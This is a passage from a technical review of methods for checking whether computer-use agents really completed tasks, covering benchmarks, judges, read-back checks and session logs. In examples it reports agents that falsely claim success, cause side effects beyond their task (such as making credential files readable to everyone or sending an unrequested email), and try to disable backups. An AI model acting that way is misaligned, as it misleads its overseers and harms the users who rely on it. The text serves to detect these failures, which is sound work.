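| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
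|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, final screenshot | 78.4% | 73.4% | 71.6% |
| Accuracy, script | 82.4% | 75.9% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy, VeriCUA | 90.5% | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| Failed runs passed, final screenshot | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Failed runs passed, script | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| Failed runs passed, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |

Judging from the final screenshot therefore meant passing between about one in six and one in four of the failed runs. A reviewer with the full record would probably do better. VeriCUA's figures are lower partly because it abstained on 18% to 30% of runs, and the researchers counted each abstention as a "fail" verdict.

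Access to the machine's state didn't help much by itself. On AndroidWorld, the script passed slightly more failed runs than the screenshot judge did. Sun and colleagues explain that a script written without first looking at the application can search the wrong place.

Two phone tasks show both kinds of mistake. In one, the user asked for a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. The screenshot judge and the script both passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store. In the other, the agent had to put items in a playback queue in a certain order. The app's database held the right queue, but the screenshot judge and the script both failed the run.

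The cleanest comparison uses VeriCUA itself, with and without the ability to read stored data, on one set of AndroidWorld runs. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Screen only | Screen and stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Successes confirmed | 19 of 33 | 29 of 33 |
| Failures established | 10 of 41 | 29 of 41 |
| Failures passed | 3 | 3 |
| Successes failed | 1 | 0 |
| Undecided | 41 | 13 |

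Reading stored data settled another 28 of the 74 runs, or 38%. A file or database read supported every additional correct decision. But VeriCUA still passed three failed runs, so the main benefit was to replace "can't tell" with an answer. Most human reviewers are less strict than VeriCUA and would have guessed in many of those cases, often correctly.

### VeriCUA with recordings alone

VeriCUA can also work from a recording, which holds the screenshots, the action log and sometimes the accessibility tree. On five sets of recorded runs, it was 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the best of three simpler judges.

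VeriCUA's accuracy was higher with recordings than on the live machine, at 94.3% versus 90.5% on AndroidWorld and 86.3% versus 79.5% on OSWorld. This doesn't mean that recordings are better evidence, because the two settings treat undecided runs differently. On the live machine, an undecided run counts as a "fail", whereas with a recording VeriCUA falls back on a quick first impression of the run. When it reached a verdict on the live machine, it was right 95.1% of the time on AndroidWorld and 88.7% on OSWorld. The two settings may also have used different runs.

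On WebArena recordings, VeriCUA could settle 33% of the runs from evidence it found in the screenshots alone. Adding the accessibility tree raised this to 75%, but accuracy stayed at 80.0%, so the first impressions that the new evidence replaced must have been right about as often. The added evidence still matters to an auditor who has to justify a conclusion to someone else.

The simpler judges made some mistakes even though the evidence was in the screenshots. In one desktop recording, the agent had to centre some text but left it at the top. One frame showed this in a preview, but the simpler judges all passed the run after seeing that the agent had finished exporting the file. In a phone recording, a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one the agent chose.

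A stronger model can make up for some of this. *OSReward* (2026) provides one of the five sets, 1,019 human-labelled recorded runs. VeriCUA judged 87.2% of them correctly, while Claude Opus 4.8, reading the last few frames in a single call, got 89.7%. On the hardest 284 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, slightly behind VeriCUA's 70.4%.

### SCOUT and harm after a finished task

An agent can complete its task and still do damage along the way, for example by overwriting the source files of a spreadsheet. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, built a checker for this at Columbia University. It works in two stages:

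- One model receives the instruction, the first screenshot and the list of actions, but no tools. It writes down what a successful and safe run should involve. The researchers remove the agent's own reasoning first, because its claims about safety may be wrong.
- A second model uses that list to investigate the machine. It can run commands, operate the programs and retrieve any screenshot from the run.

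The researchers compared SCOUT with judges that see only screenshots and with two that can also inspect the machine, IRA and VAGEN. IRA, from Shi, Wu and colleagues' *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), lists the conditions for success and then checks them with tools. VAGEN, from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), inspects the machine only if the screenshots aren't enough to judge the run.

The table shows results with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. The completion and unsafe scores are F1 scores on AutoElicit-Bench, a set of ordinary tasks in which agents may do harm. The unsafe score is high only if a checker flags most unsafe runs and few safe ones. The last column shows accuracy on OS-Blind, a set of tasks designed to end in harm.

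| Checker | What it can examine | Completion | Unsafe | OS-Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Last screenshot | 43.5 | 11.1 | 26.4% |
| ZeroGUI | All screenshots | 56.7 | 69.1 | 70.0% |
| IRA | First and last screenshots, machine | 68.6 | 38.9 | 43.6% |
| VAGEN | Screenshots, then machine | 68.7 | 29.4 | 39.2% |
| SCOUT | All screenshots, machine | 74.5 | 75.4 | 76.4% |

The checkers that could inspect the machine were better at judging completion, but ZeroGUI judged safety much better with screenshots alone than IRA and VAGEN did with tools. Chen and colleagues argue that IRA and VAGEN could investigate but not identify what to look for. Their own test supports this, because SCOUT's unsafe score fell from 75.4 to 53.1 when one model had to list what to look for and investigate in the same conversation. A human reviewer with full access to a disk might also not know what to look for.

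SCOUT's lead over ZeroGUI is less certain. Checkers that inspect the machine need a live one, so each judged its own new runs, while the screenshot judges shared one saved set. Some of the difference could therefore come from the runs. OS-Blind is also an imperfect test, because a checker that called every run unsafe would probably score well on its tasks, none of which can be completed safely.

Chen and colleagues describe two cases where checking the machine's state added evidence to the screenshots. In one, a task about file permissions, the screenshots didn't show which files the agent had changed. SCOUT inspected the disk and found that hidden credential databases outside the task's scope had become readable by everyone. A reviewer with only the screenshots would have had no reason to suspect those files in particular.

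In the other case, the user asked the agent only to add recipients to an email, but the agent clicked "Send". SCOUT found a "Sending" dialog on the current screen. This case is weaker evidence that inspecting the machine helps, since the action log would also contain the click. The dialog confirms that the program had started to send the email, but not that the email arrived.

SCOUT did less well on system sabotage. Chen and colleagues examined the cases it missed and found that it tends to rely on outcomes and give too little weight to the agent's intent. Suppose the dental clinic's office agent tried to turn off the backups but lacked permission. The machine would look untouched afterwards, and only the action log would show the attempt. Reviewers who can inspect the machine therefore still need the log.

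### One frame and two frames

Abrich measured how well a small image model could detect silent failures on OSWorld-Verified from one or two screenshots. The first test used 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.5 in ten desktop programs, of which 57 were silent failures. With one screenshot, the model's AUROC was 0.523, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Before any adjustment, it flagged 35% of the failures and 38% of the successes.

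This fits the argument that a single frame can't show what is off-screen, but the model's limitations probably contributed too. It had only four billion parameters, and Abrich had trained it on 1,800 artificial web forms. In the VeriCUA study, the larger model that judged OSWorld runs from the final screenshot was right 73.4% of the time.

Checking more frames separately can produce more false alarms. When a model checked every step, it raised at least one false alarm in each of the 63 successful runs. Small chances add up over many steps, as they did with trackers over many sites. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a successful 25-step run has a 72% chance of at least one. This is another reason to concentrate checks on the few steps that commit something.

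In the second test, which used the first and last frames, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.79. This test used a different set of 160 runs, so the result isn't directly comparable with 0.523. The gain also can't be attributed entirely to the second frame, because Abrich also trained the model on 440 desktop runs from other programs. Most of the improvement came from the image editor GIMP, where AUROC went from 0.50 to 0.91. With a threshold that gave six false alarms in 87 successful runs, the model caught 38 of the 73 failures.

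Abrich gives the 45% figure two different meanings. In the results, it is the approximate share of silent failures that were errors in files, mail folders or settings, which screenshots can't show. In the abstract and the limitations, it is the approximate share of these hidden errors that the model misses. The counts fit the first meaning better, because the model missed 35 of the 73 failures (48%) and the results present the hidden errors as the failures that remained.

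The 45% is therefore best read as a share of the failed runs, or about 33 failures (21% of all 160 runs). Abrich gives no count by cause, so it isn't clear how many of the 35 were invisible in the screenshots and how many the small model overlooked.

### AgentHorizon

The recordings in *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) are much longer, with a median of 121 steps. To create failures that look like successes, the researchers had people write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one. Pairing a recording with the other instruction produces a failed run in which someone competently carried out the wrong instruction. After review, the benchmark had 523 successful and 850 failed runs.

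The researchers set aside 162 runs for development and divided the rest by difficulty. Three models each judged every remaining run eight times, and a run went into the harder group if at most 18 of the 24 judgments were correct. The table gives error rates for some of the better judges. "Selected" means the judge could choose which screenshots and log entries to open, and "all at once" means it received the whole recording in one request. None of the judges in the table could inspect the machine.

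| Judge | How it read the run | Successes rejected, harder runs | Failures passed, harder runs | Average of the two, easier runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Selected | 28.2% | 10.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 43.6% | 19.3% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Selected | 34.4% | 10.3% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Selected | 23.3% | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Selected | 24.7% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
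| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 6.2% | 38.5% | 4.0% |

Current models would presumably make fewer mistakes than these older ones. The choice of judge also depends on which kind of mistake is worse. GPT-5.5 passed few failed runs but rejected over a quarter of the successful ones, while Qwen did roughly the opposite when it read everything at once.

Unwanted side effects were the hardest type of failure to identify. In one recording, someone completed the requested project update but also posted it to a channel for all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it. The best judge both rejected the run and named the right type of failure in only 24.1% of the 232 runs with side effects. Some judges may have rejected more of these runs but named the wrong type of failure.

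The researchers also gave a judge less of the record. With only the instruction and the final frame, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 49.1%, no better than guessing. With the instruction and the action log but no screenshots, it was 57.7%. The final frame is particularly unhelpful because both recordings in a pair end with a finished piece of work.

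### Evidence that was missing and evidence that was misread

Lù and colleagues don't count how many of the judges' errors came from missing evidence. But reviewers confirmed each of the 850 failures by checking the recording against the swapped instruction, so the recordings must usually have contained the evidence. In one run, the instruction asked for a triangle in a logo and the frames clearly show a pentagon. When a judge passed a failed run, it had probably overlooked or misread something.

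This result has two limitations. Judges that received everything at once got screenshots reduced to 512 by 332 pixels, which could make small text unreadable. The researchers also excluded 327 recordings from the examples of success because reviewers had concerns they couldn't resolve. The screen may not have shown enough to settle some of those concerns, and if so, the benchmark leaves out the runs where screenshots are least adequate.

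*CUARewardBench* (2025) counted the causes of 53 errors by judges that saw only screenshots. Faulty reasoning caused 19 and misread images caused 16. Only one (1.9%), involving the size of a file in GIMP, came from evidence that was absent from the screenshots. The other 17 had other causes.

That share is probably too low for two reasons. First, people labelled the runs from saved recordings. If a failure left no trace in the recording, a person could easily have labelled the run a success, as the judge did, and the judge's verdict would then count as correct. Second, the judges were open models from 2025 or earlier that often misread what they saw. Better judges should misread less, but errors from missing evidence would remain. If the 52 other errors fell to nine, the single GIMP case would make up 10% of the total.

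*MobileGym* (2026) also suggests that how judges read the screenshots is a large part of the problem. In an audit of 118 phone runs, excluding obvious failures, a screenshot judge was wrong on 12 (10.2%). A different model had the same total error rate on the same recordings, but its errors were split differently between the two agents tested. If evidence missing from the screenshots had caused all the errors, both judges would probably have been wrong on the same runs.

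In a check of 518 intermediate goals, *WindowsWorld* found that its judge wrongly passed some when another window covered the real state, and wrongly failed others when the agent had reached the right state and then minimised the window. These errors were exceptions, and the judge's verdicts generally matched those of human annotators.

A judge can also lose evidence that the screenshots contain. The judge in *EVIDENT* (2026) first turns screenshots into written notes, then reasons from the notes. In one case, the notes left out details of a photograph, so the later stages couldn't confirm a claim that the original screenshot supported. A manager who reads only a written summary of a session can miss evidence in the same way.

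### Why these figures aren't rates for deployed agents

How often screenshots are insufficient depends heavily on the tasks. Shi and colleagues collected 321 desktop runs and sorted them by what a judge has to examine. For 192 runs, the judge had to examine a file that the agent had produced, and for 89, a setting or some other hidden state. Only 40 could typically be judged from the screen. So 88% needed more than a screenshot, but the researchers built the set to emphasise hidden state. A judge who sees only screenshots can still be right about such runs, because a file that the agent appears to have saved usually does exist.

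Researchers also choose runs that make a useful test. *CUARewardBench* leaves out tasks that no agent could do and those that nearly all could, and aims for a balance of successes and failures. In AgentHorizon, 62% of the runs are failures by design. On AutoElicit-Bench, 30.2% of an agent's runs were unsafe when it received no safety feedback, but the rate may be lower in ordinary use, such as managing a clinic's bookings.

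The failure rate makes a large difference to how far anyone can trust a screenshot verdict. If a share f of runs fail, and a judge passes a share b of the failures and g of the successes, then the chance that a passed run is really a failure is

P(failed | passed) = fb / (fb + (1 − f)g)

In the OSWorld test of VeriCUA, the agent failed 55.7% of its runs. The screenshot judge passed 27.9% of the failures and 75.0% of the successes, so about 32% of the runs it passed were failures. If the agent had failed only 5% of its runs and the judge had passed failures and successes at the same rates, that share would have been about 2%.

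However, the judge might not stay equally accurate. An agent can correct many of the mistakes it sees on the screen, so the failures that remain may tend to be ones that don't show there. A more reliable agent could then fail less often, but a reviewer would miss a larger share of its failures.

The grading programs that supply the reference answers are sometimes wrong too. A program checks only the conditions its author thought of, so it may reject a valid result in an unexpected form. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found that such programs tend to underreport the success of web agents. On live OSWorld runs, VeriCUA passed 28 runs that the official grader had failed, and about 18 of them had in fact succeeded.

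In a separate audit, Sun and colleagues found that VeriCUA contradicted the official answer in 81 of 814 recorded runs. They had a model from another family judge these 81 again. It agreed with VeriCUA on 51 and with the official answer on 20, and reached no firm verdict on the other ten. But it was given only the agent's log and up to ten screenshots per run, so it couldn't detect anything missing from them.

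Safety labels can have a similar weakness. For AutoElicit-Bench, Chen and colleagues used labels from an automatic summary and evaluation of each run. If SCOUT found harm on the disk that the summary had missed, this would count as a false alarm.

To estimate the rate for its own agent, the clinic could pick sessions at random, including ones that looked fine, have one person judge each from the screenshots alone, and have another compare those verdicts with what the clinic's systems had stored. If 200 sessions produced no disagreement, the clinic could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1.5%, as long as the agent and the software stayed the same.

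## Checking the stored record after each committing step

An audit like this finds a wrong record only after the session has ended. A harness can instead check the record right after each committing step, while the agent may still be able to correct it. CommitJIT, the software by Abrich mentioned in earlier sections, does this. It wraps around an existing agent, so Abrich could test the same agent with and without it. Abrich's company sells services based on CommitJIT, but several of the published results are unflattering to the product.

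### From the rule check to the committed entry

Suppose the dental clinic's office agent has to record a $150 payment in a patient's account. CommitJIT doesn't interfere while the agent finds the account. When the agent is about to click "Save", it goes through five steps:

1. It checks the planned action against a set of rules. The amount and patient number must come from the documents supplied for the task, the agent must have any consent it needs, and nothing may be covering the button. If a check fails, CommitJIT stops for a person. If its log shows that the agent has already saved this payment, it skips the action.
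2. It writes a "pending" entry to a log on disk, which identifies the payment and the current screen.
3. It lets the click go ahead.
4. It does a read-back, which means finding the saved record and comparing it with what the task called for.
5. If they match, it adds a "committed" entry. If they don't, it tells the agent which fields differ, such as an amount of 15 where it expected 150, and allows up to two repairs. If that fails, it hands the task to a person.

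The pending entry has to come before the click, so that a crash just afterwards still leaves a sign that the payment might exist. (This is the log whose benefit after a crash turned out to be fewer calls to the model, not fewer duplicates.)

The rule checks need more than a screenshot of the button. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes another program that approves or blocks agents' actions, notes that permission can depend on stored data, earlier actions, what the user has seen, and whether the agent has already tried the same action. For example, a second $150 payment could be a duplicate or the next instalment, and the form would look the same either way.

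One of these checks is a small trained model that looks for hostile instructions in the text the agent has read, so Abrich's description of the checks as deterministic, with no false alarms, can't be right for all of them. In one test with a strict threshold, the model blocked all 96 attacks, but the agents completed only 17 of 32 harmless tasks, down from 25. With a looser threshold and checks only at committing steps, three attacks succeeded and the agents completed 28 harmless tasks.

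### Grades of read-back

CommitJIT can read a record back in four ways. The last column of the table lists problems from earlier sections that each method could still miss.

| Grade | What CommitJIT examines | What could still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Same screen | The page after the save: no unsaved changes, no error message, and the saved values or a confirmation number in view | A page that shows the change before the server accepts it |
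| Reopened record | The record, opened again by its identifier | A cached copy, or a save that the server later refuses |
| Separate session | The record, opened in a different browser session that can only read | A save that the server later refuses |
| Database or file | The stored values, and the number of rows before and after | A later change, or a failure in another system that should have received the data |

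Only the same-screen check is always available. It is a more careful version of looking at a confirmation page, so the optimistic booking page described earlier could pass if the check ran before the refusal arrived. Reopening the payment would usually show that it was missing. A separate session also avoids anything the first browser has kept in memory, and a database query bypasses the web pages, but many businesses can't or won't give an agent's harness that kind of access.

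At the end of a session, CommitJIT produces a digitally signed receipt that records the weakest grade of check it used. If it reopened two records but checked a third only on the same screen, the receipt gives "same screen" for the whole session. CommitJIT labels a check based only on pixels "visual only" and never counts it as verified. The signature lets a reviewer detect later changes to the receipt but doesn't make the check more reliable, so the grade is the first thing to look at.

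### Why it checks only committing steps

As the desktop tests showed, a checker that examines every action has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly objects to each good step with probability ε, independently, then for a successful run of T steps

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

With ε = 5%, this gives the earlier figure of 72% for 25 steps. If only two of those steps commit something and the checker examines only those two, the figure falls to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

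Real false alarms aren't independent. A checker that misreads a dark colour scheme will probably do so on every screen, and then 25 checks may be little more likely to produce a false alarm than one. The figure for two checks depends less on independence, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, here 10%, however the false alarms are related.

Abrich adds that skipping the other steps loses nothing, because if stored state changes only at committing steps, every error in it must come from one of them. This holds for stored state, but an agent can also break a rule just by looking at something. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sales assistant who isn't allowed to open financial reports. CommitJIT therefore also checks steps to which a rule applies. Waiting until the commit can also waste work,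 since an agent that opens the wrong patient's account at step 3 may fill in the whole form before anything stops it.

Some researchers recommend the opposite. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) advises taking a new screenshot after every action and comparing it with the expected result. *EchoPath* (2026) uses a model to compare the screenshots from before and after a step. The disagreement is largely about what happens after an alarm. A 72% chance of a false alarm is disastrous if an alarm ends the run, but not if the agent only checks again, which takes a few seconds. *EchoPath*'s checker can also answer "progressed" or "pending", so it doesn't have to treat every unclear screen as a failure.

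Even when few steps are checked, each check must be accurate. On screens from an unfamiliar medical records system, Abrich's small image model wrongly flagged 66 of 67 good screens, so even a single check would nearly always have stopped the run. After the model was adjusted to use the first few harmless screens of each session as a baseline, it flagged none of 64.

A direct comparison of the two approaches covered only eight tasks on a shop administration site. Checking only committing steps took 11 model calls and left one silent error, compared with 59 calls and three silent errors when checking every step. The reduction in calls is clear, but the difference in errors could easily be due to chance, and the agent didn't complete any task correctly under either method.

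### Silent errors and completed work

The silent error rate means little by itself, so Abrich also reports the verified completion rate. In the same symbols, it is

VCR = (1/M) Σ Aᵢ Cᵢ (1 − Pᵢ)

This is the share of runs that the system accepted as complete and that really were complete, with no rule broken. Since every accepted run is either a silent error or a verified completion, the two rates add up to the share of runs accepted. The chance that an accepted run is wrong is therefore

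SER / (SER + VCR)

Abrich's headline results leave this third figure out, but it follows from the other two.

Abrich tested CommitJIT on four benchmarks of office and medical work:

- **ST-WebAgentBench** has 375 tasks on a code-hosting site, a shop administration site and a customer database. Each task comes with rules, such as asking before an irreversible action or not inventing missing details. Abrich used 44 runs by GPT-5.4.
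- **HealthAdminBench**, the set of insurance and records tasks described earlier, appears twice. The 52 runs are 26 tasks by two models, with a version of CommitJIT that looks for evidence across tabs and refuses to approve a run without it. The 135 runs cover the full benchmark with another model and a general version of CommitJIT that had no clinic rules.
- **ERPBench**, from the consulting company Accenture, uses business software called ERPNext. Abrich ran 16 tasks.
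- **MedHarnessBench** combines 342 tasks from three healthcare benchmarks. Tang and Wang (2026), in *MedHarnessBench*, use it to study how much an agent's harness contributes. Abrich ran 12 tasks of the kind a physician would do.

The table gives the number of runs without CommitJIT and then with it. Some of the counts follow from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Runs | Silent errors | p | Verified completions | Accepted runs that were wrong |
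|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-WebAgentBench | 44 | 42 → 12 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 → 3 | 95% → 80% |
| HealthAdminBench, checks across tabs | 52 | 32 → 1 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 20 → 6 | 62% → 14% |
| HealthAdminBench, no clinic rules | 135 | 44 → 24 | 0.00054 | 9 → 5 | 83% → 83% |
| ERPBench | 16 | 5 → 0 | 0.0625 | 11 → 13 | 31% → 0% |
| MedHarnessBench | 12 | 11 → 0 | 0.00098 | 1 → 0 | 92% → none accepted |

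Silent errors fell in every test, and only the drop on ERPBench could plausibly be due to chance. The reasons for the drops were quite different.

On ST-WebAgentBench, CommitJIT stopped 29 runs, all of which had failed. Checks at the committing steps reduced silent errors from 42 to 22, and adding a table of rules and asking the user questions before acting reduced them to 12. But the agent was so poor at these tasks that 12 of the 15 runs CommitJIT accepted were wrong. In a larger test of 100 runs with a different agent, 25 of the 31 accepted runs were wrong.

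The 52 runs on HealthAdminBench show the trade-off most clearly. CommitJIT let through only one silent error, 31 fewer than the unchecked agent, but it stopped 45 runs, 17 of which were correct. If each stop takes a person the same amount of time to handle, this is worthwhile when a silent error is more than about one and a half times as bad as a stop, as a wrong insurance claim probably is. Still, a clinic that has to handle 45 of 52 tasks itself might doubt that the agent is useful.

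The full HealthAdminBench result is the least encouraging. Silent errors nearly halved because CommitJIT accepted fewer runs, 29 instead of 53, but an accepted run was just as likely to be wrong as before. The drop in verified completions, from nine to five, could be chance (p = 0.22). The two HealthAdminBench tests differ in the model, the tasks and the version of CommitJIT, so it is unclear which of these caused the results to differ.

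CommitJIT did best on ERPBench, where it accepted 13 runs, all correct, and declined three, all failures. It checked two of the 13 using the server's reply to the save, without a read-back on the screen. The methods differed on silent errors in only five runs. All five favoured CommitJIT, but a sign test on five runs can't give a p-value below 0.0625. The gain of two verified completions could also be due to chance (p = 0.5).

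Silent errors can fall without reducing completed work. On 20 tasks from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark of desktop tasks, silent errors fell from seven to one (p = 0.031) while verified completions stayed at 12. CommitJIT could undo file changes in these tasks, and did so seven times. An earlier version with stricter completion checks had cut verified completions from 11 to four on the same tasks.

Tang and Wang also found mixed effects with their own harness, which verifies actions but also helps the agent gather evidence and keep track of its work. The harness improved task success in 19 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. On HealthAdminBench, Qwen3.7-Max's success score rose from 0.252 to 0.481, while GPT-5.4's fell from 0.267 to 0.105, even though that model completed more of each task's individual parts. Because the harness changes several things at once, these results don't show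 how much of the effect came from verification, but developers should test a checker with the model that will use it.

### The remote-desktop trial

Many clinics use medical software through a remote desktop, which sends the screen as compressed video, so the harness has no DOM to read. Abrich tested CommitJIT in this setting with 105 runs on two medical records programs, and compared the results with the programs' databases. CommitJIT replayed recorded procedures without calling a language model, so the trial tested its checks, not an agent's decisions.

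It never saved anything to the wrong record. It confirmed 55 saves and correctly stopped ten runs in which two records looked almost identical. It wrongly stopped the other 40 runs, which were 42% of the 95 that should have gone ahead.

The causes were mostly trivial. Some runs stopped because the picture had shifted by one or two pixels, and others because the text cursor was still blinking or the video hadn't finished sharpening. Ten stopped because the recorded procedure had included an automatically selected row in the expected screen. Waiting for the picture to settle and allowing small shifts would presumably prevent many of these stops, but looser checks might also let a wrong save through.

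Zero errors in 105 runs gives an upper limit of about 3.5% for the true error rate, at 95% confidence. If none of the stopped runs saved anything, the 55 saves are a fairer denominator, and the limit rises to about 6.5%.

### Unwritten rules and professional judgment

A read-back compares the saved record with what the task called for, so it can't detect when that expectation is wrong. Suppose the clinic always sends refunds above $500 to the manager, but nobody has written this down. If the agent saves a $600 refund, CommitJIT finds $600 in the account and the check passes, even though the refund should have gone to the manager.

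Rules like this are easy to overlook. Healthcare administrators helped write the HealthAdminBench tasks, but two experts who reviewed a sample for Bedi and colleagues found that some tasks on refused claims lacked necessary routing rules or eligibility checks.

Demonstrations can supply some of the missing rules. On 50 such tasks, an agent using Gemini 4 made 31 silent errors without CommitJIT. After CommitJIT had derived rules from ten demonstrations, the agent made one, but verified completions fell from 19 to ten. When CommitJIT could ask a simulated person for missing details, which it did about once every three tasks, verified completions rose to 16 and silent errors to five. Real staff might answer less reliably than the simulated person.

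Professional judgment is harder to check because no rule settles it. On MedHarnessBench, CommitJIT could confirm that the agent had written a note or saved an order, but not that the order was right for the patient. It therefore declined to approve any of the 12 runs. An earlier version had approved all 12, and all 12 were wrong. Declining is better, but it leaves the medical decision to a person, although the read-back saves that person from checking whether the order reached the system.

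### Committing steps that nobody recognises

CommitJIT has to identify which steps commit something. On a page with autosave, typing the amount already changes the record, so a program that waits for the "Save" button checks too late. Treating every field as a committing step would solve this but bring back some of the false alarms. With 12 fields and a 5% false-alarm rate per field, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 46%.

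A simple definition of a committing step works well when actions have clear names. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the company's agent Work asks for approval before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an outside system. If the agent calls a function named "send email", the harness can apply that rule directly. A click at a screen position gives the harness much less information about what the action will do.

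*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can predict the effect of a click. Annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Training a small model on the labels raised the share of high-risk actions it recognised from 20% to 76%. If a checker had a 76% chance of recognising each committing step, independently, it would catch both steps in a two-commit task only 58% of the time. Current models are presumably better, but even the annotators sometimes learned what an action did only after carrying it out, so they could change their labels afterwards.

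Zheng and colleagues also list typing a review without submitting it as a safe action. This is safe on most sites, but not on one that publishes or shares drafts as the user types. A harness could look for such cases by flagging any request in the network log that sends data when no committing step is under way.

### Records that can't safely be reopened

Reopening a record to check it can have side effects. Reloading the page that follows a form may submit the form again, which is why Abrich doesn't require a reload. Opening a patient's file may lock it for other staff or add an entry to the list of people who have viewed it. A separate read-only session avoids some of these effects, but it still adds an entry to that list.

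Other actions leave no suitable record to reopen. The clinic can check that an email is in its own "Sent" folder, but not that the insurer received it. After a deletion, a search should find nothing, but a mistyped search would also find nothing. Looking up a neighbouring record that should still exist would at least show that the search works.

Delayed saves are the most awkward case because a repair can do more harm than the original problem. If a clinic processes its bookings every evening, an agent told at noon to repair a missing booking might submit a second one. Looking up the record first wouldn't help, since it doesn't exist yet. Leaving the entry as "pending" and checking again the next morning would be safer.

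## A combined session log: what each source adds and costs

A read-back shows whether the saved record is right. A reviewer who also needs to know how it went wrong, or who else received the data, will need several logs.

Suppose the dental clinic's manager asks the office agent to order 20 boxes of latex gloves from a supplier's website, with free delivery, and to record the order in the stock spreadsheet. The first of the eight steps goes normally, and each of the others contains one of the seven gaps.

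1. The agent picks medium gloves from a list of products.
2. It copies the delivery details from a spreadsheet into the order form. The copied row has a hidden column with the clinic's alarm code. The form reads the whole row but displays only the address.
3. It types the manager's email address, which a script immediately sends to a tracker.
4. It adds the gloves to the basket. For two seconds, a notice explains that latex is out of stock and the supplier will send vinyl. The basket still lists "Gloves, medium".
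5. It opens the clinic's budget page in another tab but switches back before the page loads. Under a rule on that page, orders above $150 need the owner's approval.
6. It clicks "Free delivery", but the options have just moved, so the click selects "Express, $18".
7. It clicks "Place order" before the harness takes another screenshot. The next page thanks the clinic for its order, but the supplier has put the order on hold to check the card.
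8. It adds a line to the stock spreadsheet and presses Ctrl+S, which changes nothing on the screen.

In the table, "Yes" means a source settles the point, and "Clue" means it gives a reviewer a reason to look further. The DOM column assumes the harness saves the DOM of every tab, any changes to it, and the element that received each click.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Screenshots | Action log | Clipboard events | DOM | Tab inventory | Network log | File changes | Server record |
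|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which gloves the site offered | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Clue | – | – |
| 2. The paste included the alarm code | – | – | Yes | – | – | Clue | – | – |
| 3. A tracker received the email address | – | – | – | Clue | – | Yes | – | – |
| 4. The supplier will send vinyl | – | – | – | Yes | – | Clue | – | Yes |
| 5. The order needed approval | – | – | – | Yes | Clue | Clue | – | – |
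| 6. The click selected express delivery | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| 7. The order is on hold | – | – | – | – | – | Clue | – | Yes |
| 8. The spreadsheet reached the disk | – | Clue | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |

If the clinic could add only two sources to its screenshots and action log, the network log and the server record would probably be the best choice. Together they settle four of the seven hidden points, including all three that affect the order itself. The supplier holds the server record, but the clinic can usually see the relevant part on its account page.

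The action log has no "Yes" in the table, but a reviewer still needs it to tell the agent's changes from anyone else's. Screenshots also help explain a decision, because they show what the model was shown. The counts come from an invented session in which nearly everything goes wrong, so they don't indicate how often each source would matter in practice.

### Tying the entries together

The harness can number each action and attach that number to everything it saves, such as screenshots and tab inventories. Some products already supply part of this link between actions and records. In OpenAI's interface, each returned screenshot carries the ID of the call that requested the actions. Steel, which hosts browsers for agents, recommends storing OpenAI's response and call IDs with the task ID and Steel's session ID.

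Entries from a server or a disk normally have no step number, so a reviewer has to match them by time. If a step lasts L seconds, another clock is wrong by δ seconds, and events fall at random within the step, then

share of events assigned to the wrong step = min(1, |δ|/L)

With eight-second steps and a two-second error, a quarter of the events would end up in the wrong step. Smaller errors can matter too, because the effects of a click usually follow within a fraction of a second. Suppose the agent clicks "Place order" at 10:06:12.0 and the request reaches the supplier 0.2 seconds later. If the supplier's clock is half a second behind, its log will give the time as 10:06:11.7, and the order will seem to come before the click that caused it.

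The harness can estimate the error from any request that the server stamps with a time. If the harness sends the request at t₁ and gets the reply at t₂, and the server's stamp is tₛ, then

δ ≈ tₛ − (t₁ + t₂)/2

If the timestamp is precise, the estimate is off by at most half the round-trip time. The date in an ordinary web response is only accurate to the second, which isn't enough to determine the order of events in this example. An order number that appears in both logs links them more reliably than any clock.

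Bernstein's *Browser / computer-use adapter (computer_use)*, the documentation for a tool that runs and records agents, describes a stricter way to link entries. For each action, the tool computes two digests:

observation = hash(screenshot before the action + digest of the page)

entry = hash(previous entry, observation, action)

Each entry depends on the one before it, so changing a single byte of a saved screenshot breaks the chain, and a later check can identify the step where this happened. The check can't detect a mistake the harness made when first recording a step. The log also stores the screen before each action, so a developer would need to add a final capture to show the result of the last one.

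### What current products keep

The table is based on the companies' documentation, including OpenAI's *Observability and usage*, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* and Microsoft's *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio*. Copilot Studio is a product for building office agents.

| Product | What it records | How long | Who can see it |
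|---|---|---|---|
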